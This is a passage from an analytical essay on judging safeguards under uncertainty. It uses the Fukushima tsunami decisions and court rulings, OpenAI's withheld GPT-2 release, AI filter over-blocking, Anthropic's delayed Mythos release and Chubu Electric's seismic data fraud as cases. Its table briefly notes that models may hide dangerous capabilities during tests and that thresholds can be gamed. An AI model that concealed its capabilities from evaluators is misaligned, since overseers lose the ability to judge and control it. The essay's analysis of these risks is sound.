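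For a rough calculation with the formula, suppose a sea wall would have cost 50 billion yen and halved the risk, and that the damage was 13.3 trillion yen, as a court later estimated. The break-even probability is then about 0.75%. At the government's estimate of 0.2% a year, the wall would have justified its cost in under four years. If TEPCO had used only a tenth of that estimate, the wall would have justified its cost in under 40 years. Nobody in 2008 knew how much the damage would be, but the 1986 Chernobyl accident had already shown that it could be enormous.

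Asking for a review was reasonable given the doubts about the estimate, but leaving the plant nearly unchanged until the review was finished was a mistake. Watertight doors and spare generators on higher ground would have cost far less than a wall, and TEPCO could have installed them sooner. At the Tokai No. 2 plant, about 100 kilometres down the coast, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was not quite complete when the 2011 wave arrived, but enough pumps survived to cool the reactor.

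### Was it foreseeable?

Japanese courts gave conflicting answers. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence in 2019. But in July 2022 the same court ruled for shareholders and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen (about $97 billion), Fortune (2022) reported. The judges considered the government's assessment reliable enough that managers had a duty to act on it. According to *News Watch*, the newsletter of the anti-nuclear group CNIC, the sum included 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning the plant and 4.6 trillion for decontamination and similar work, and most of the rest was compensation for victims.

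Courts ruled for the executives in both cases in 2025. On 5 March, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants. On 6 June, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work and the tsunami was "not foreseeable". MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) adds that the plaintiffs planned to appeal.

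These rulings are about blame, so they don't settle whether protection would have been worth the money. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a legal commentary on the criminal case, Maeda (2025) found the decision consistent with earlier negligence rulings, in which the value of the defendant's activity is one factor. If a court thinks that only closing the plant would have prevented the accident, it will want strong evidence before it punishes executives for keeping the plant open, but much weaker evidence could justify installing a watertight door.

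The evacuees' suits against the Japanese state have depended more on whether regulation would have helped. In June 2022, the Supreme Court found the state not liable, with one of four judges dissenting, because defences against the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the larger one that came. A 2024 High Court ruling, as summarised by Japan's Ministry of Justice, found the state not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Osaka also cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay 103 people about 90 million yen. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accident damage even if it was not at fault.

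A safeguard can be unjustified because the disaster is too unlikely or because the safeguard would not have stopped it. The executives' cases were mainly about the first problem, which is p in the formula, and the state's cases were about the second, which is r.

### GPT-2 and the charge of a false alarm

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, automate abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a small version but held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

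According to CSET, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was creating hype and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and its partners studied the danger. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system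 would probably need 99.9% or more.

So the capability was real, but withholding the model did little to contain it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher planned to publish a copy against OpenAI's wishes, then changed his mind. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

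The absence of known harm during those nine months is weak evidence that the caution was wrong. The delay may have prevented some misuse, and other misuse could have gone unnoticed because government propagandists hide their methods. The period after November is better evidence, because anyone could then download the full model. No known wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, so the danger from the model was probably small. But we can't infer from this what OpenAI should have believed in February. If it had correctly estimated a 5% chance of serious misuse, the harm would still have failed to appear 19 times out of 20.

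A better criticism is that other groups could build the same model. Suppose the delay cost researchers and users $1 million, and the misuse would have done $100 million of damage. If withholding the model halved the risk, it was worthwhile as long as the probability of misuse was above 2%. If withholding it removed only 5% of the risk because others could replicate the model, that probability had to be above 20%.

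A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared this decision with the earlier one about GPT-2. The evidence was much stronger for Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working attacks on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic later released a Mythos model to the public, Marcus mocked the earlier panic in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and noted that the world had not ended. But Anthropic had said from the start that a wider release would follow once it had better safeguards, so the release is poor evidence that the warning was exaggerated.

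### What too much caution costs

Fukushima also provides evidence about excessive caution. After the accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people then used less heating, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. Nobody can identify which people died because electricity was expensive, so deaths like these rarely lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry.

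AI filters do similar hidden harm. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the others. It then blocks about 1,000 legitimate questions for every dangerous one. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous question could lead to an epidemic, but some of the legitimate questions could have come from people working on a vaccine. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that biologists joke about how strict the company's safeguards are and that rivals use this as a selling point.

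A company that delays a release to add safeguards can also lose some of its lead over competitors. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Amodei was defending the company's safety record, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and he gave no dollar figure. OpenAI has likewise measured the extra computing for its Astra safeguards but not the losses from the delay.

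Such a delay harms the public less if defenders can use the model in the meantime, which they can't if the developer withholds it from everyone. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Critics also worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from likelier harms, such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, in survey experiments published in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The result is reassuring about public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about companies and regulators, whose specialists can't work on two problems at the same time.

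### How each standard goes wrong

| Standard | Tends to miss | Tends to overstate | How people can game it | Typical cost of an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal pathway | Harms that nobody can yet explain step by step | Vivid stories with unlikely steps | Add or remove details until the scenario passes or fails | Money and attention go to remote dangers |
| Measurability | Slow social harms and hidden behaviour | Dangers that are easy to test | Never develop the test | A known danger gets no safeguard |
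| Cannot-rule-out | Dangers without a threshold, or that models hide in tests | The danger from any capable model, once tests become too easy | Set the threshold high, or choose tests that the model fails | Blocked research and delayed products |
| Probability cut-off | Events missing from the records, and failures with a shared cause | Risks calculated from a series of pessimistic guesses | Split one large risk into many small ones | A disaster for which nobody has prepared |
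| Bounding worst case | Smaller, likelier accidents, and anything above the supposed maximum | Danger where the worst case is extremely rare | Choose data that lower the maximum | Expensive protection against the wrong event |
| Expert judgment | Whatever the experts' training leaves out | Dangers that the chosen experts study or fear | Choose the experts, or keep asking for more study | A mistake that a whole field shares for years |

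Most of these standards would have kept the Fukushima tsunami under consideration. Engineers could trace the path from wave to meltdown and calculate the water level, and they couldn't rule the event out. The government's estimate of its probability was far above the American cut-off. TEPCO instead relied on expert judgment while the experts disagreed, and waited for the group whose existing method gave the lower figure. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since accepted that its engineers and researchers could not estimate the scale of what happened. Whatever TEPCO's motives, asking for more study is an easy way to avoid acting on a warning, because few people will object.

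Experts can also err in the other direction, as when climate researchers treated RCP8.5 as the expected future.

GPT-2 is harder to classify. The pathway to misuse was clear, and OpenAI could not rule it out. However, fake news and phishing would not have met OpenAI's current severity threshold, so its framework would probably have left GPT-2 to the company's other safety policies.

The causal-pathway standard is especially easy to abuse when combined with the break-even formula, because exaggerating the loss, as in Pascal's mugging, lowers the break-even probability. Estimates of the loss (L) therefore need evidence just as much as estimates of the probability (p).

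A recent Japanese case shows how a company can manipulate a worst-case estimate. Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant, had to calculate the strongest shaking its reactors must withstand. It told the regulator that it had collected 20 sets of earthquake data at random and used one close to the average. But according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), the company had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 sets, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A lower maximum could have made earthquake-proofing cheaper and construction faster.

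The regulator broadly approved Chubu's figure in 2023 and learned of the fraud only through an outside tip-off in February 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Two of the company's top executives resigned in September 2026. The selected data could look entirely reasonable to a reviewer who saw nothing else. If Chubu had been required to submit all of its contractor's results, the regulator could have seen how unusual the selected ones were.
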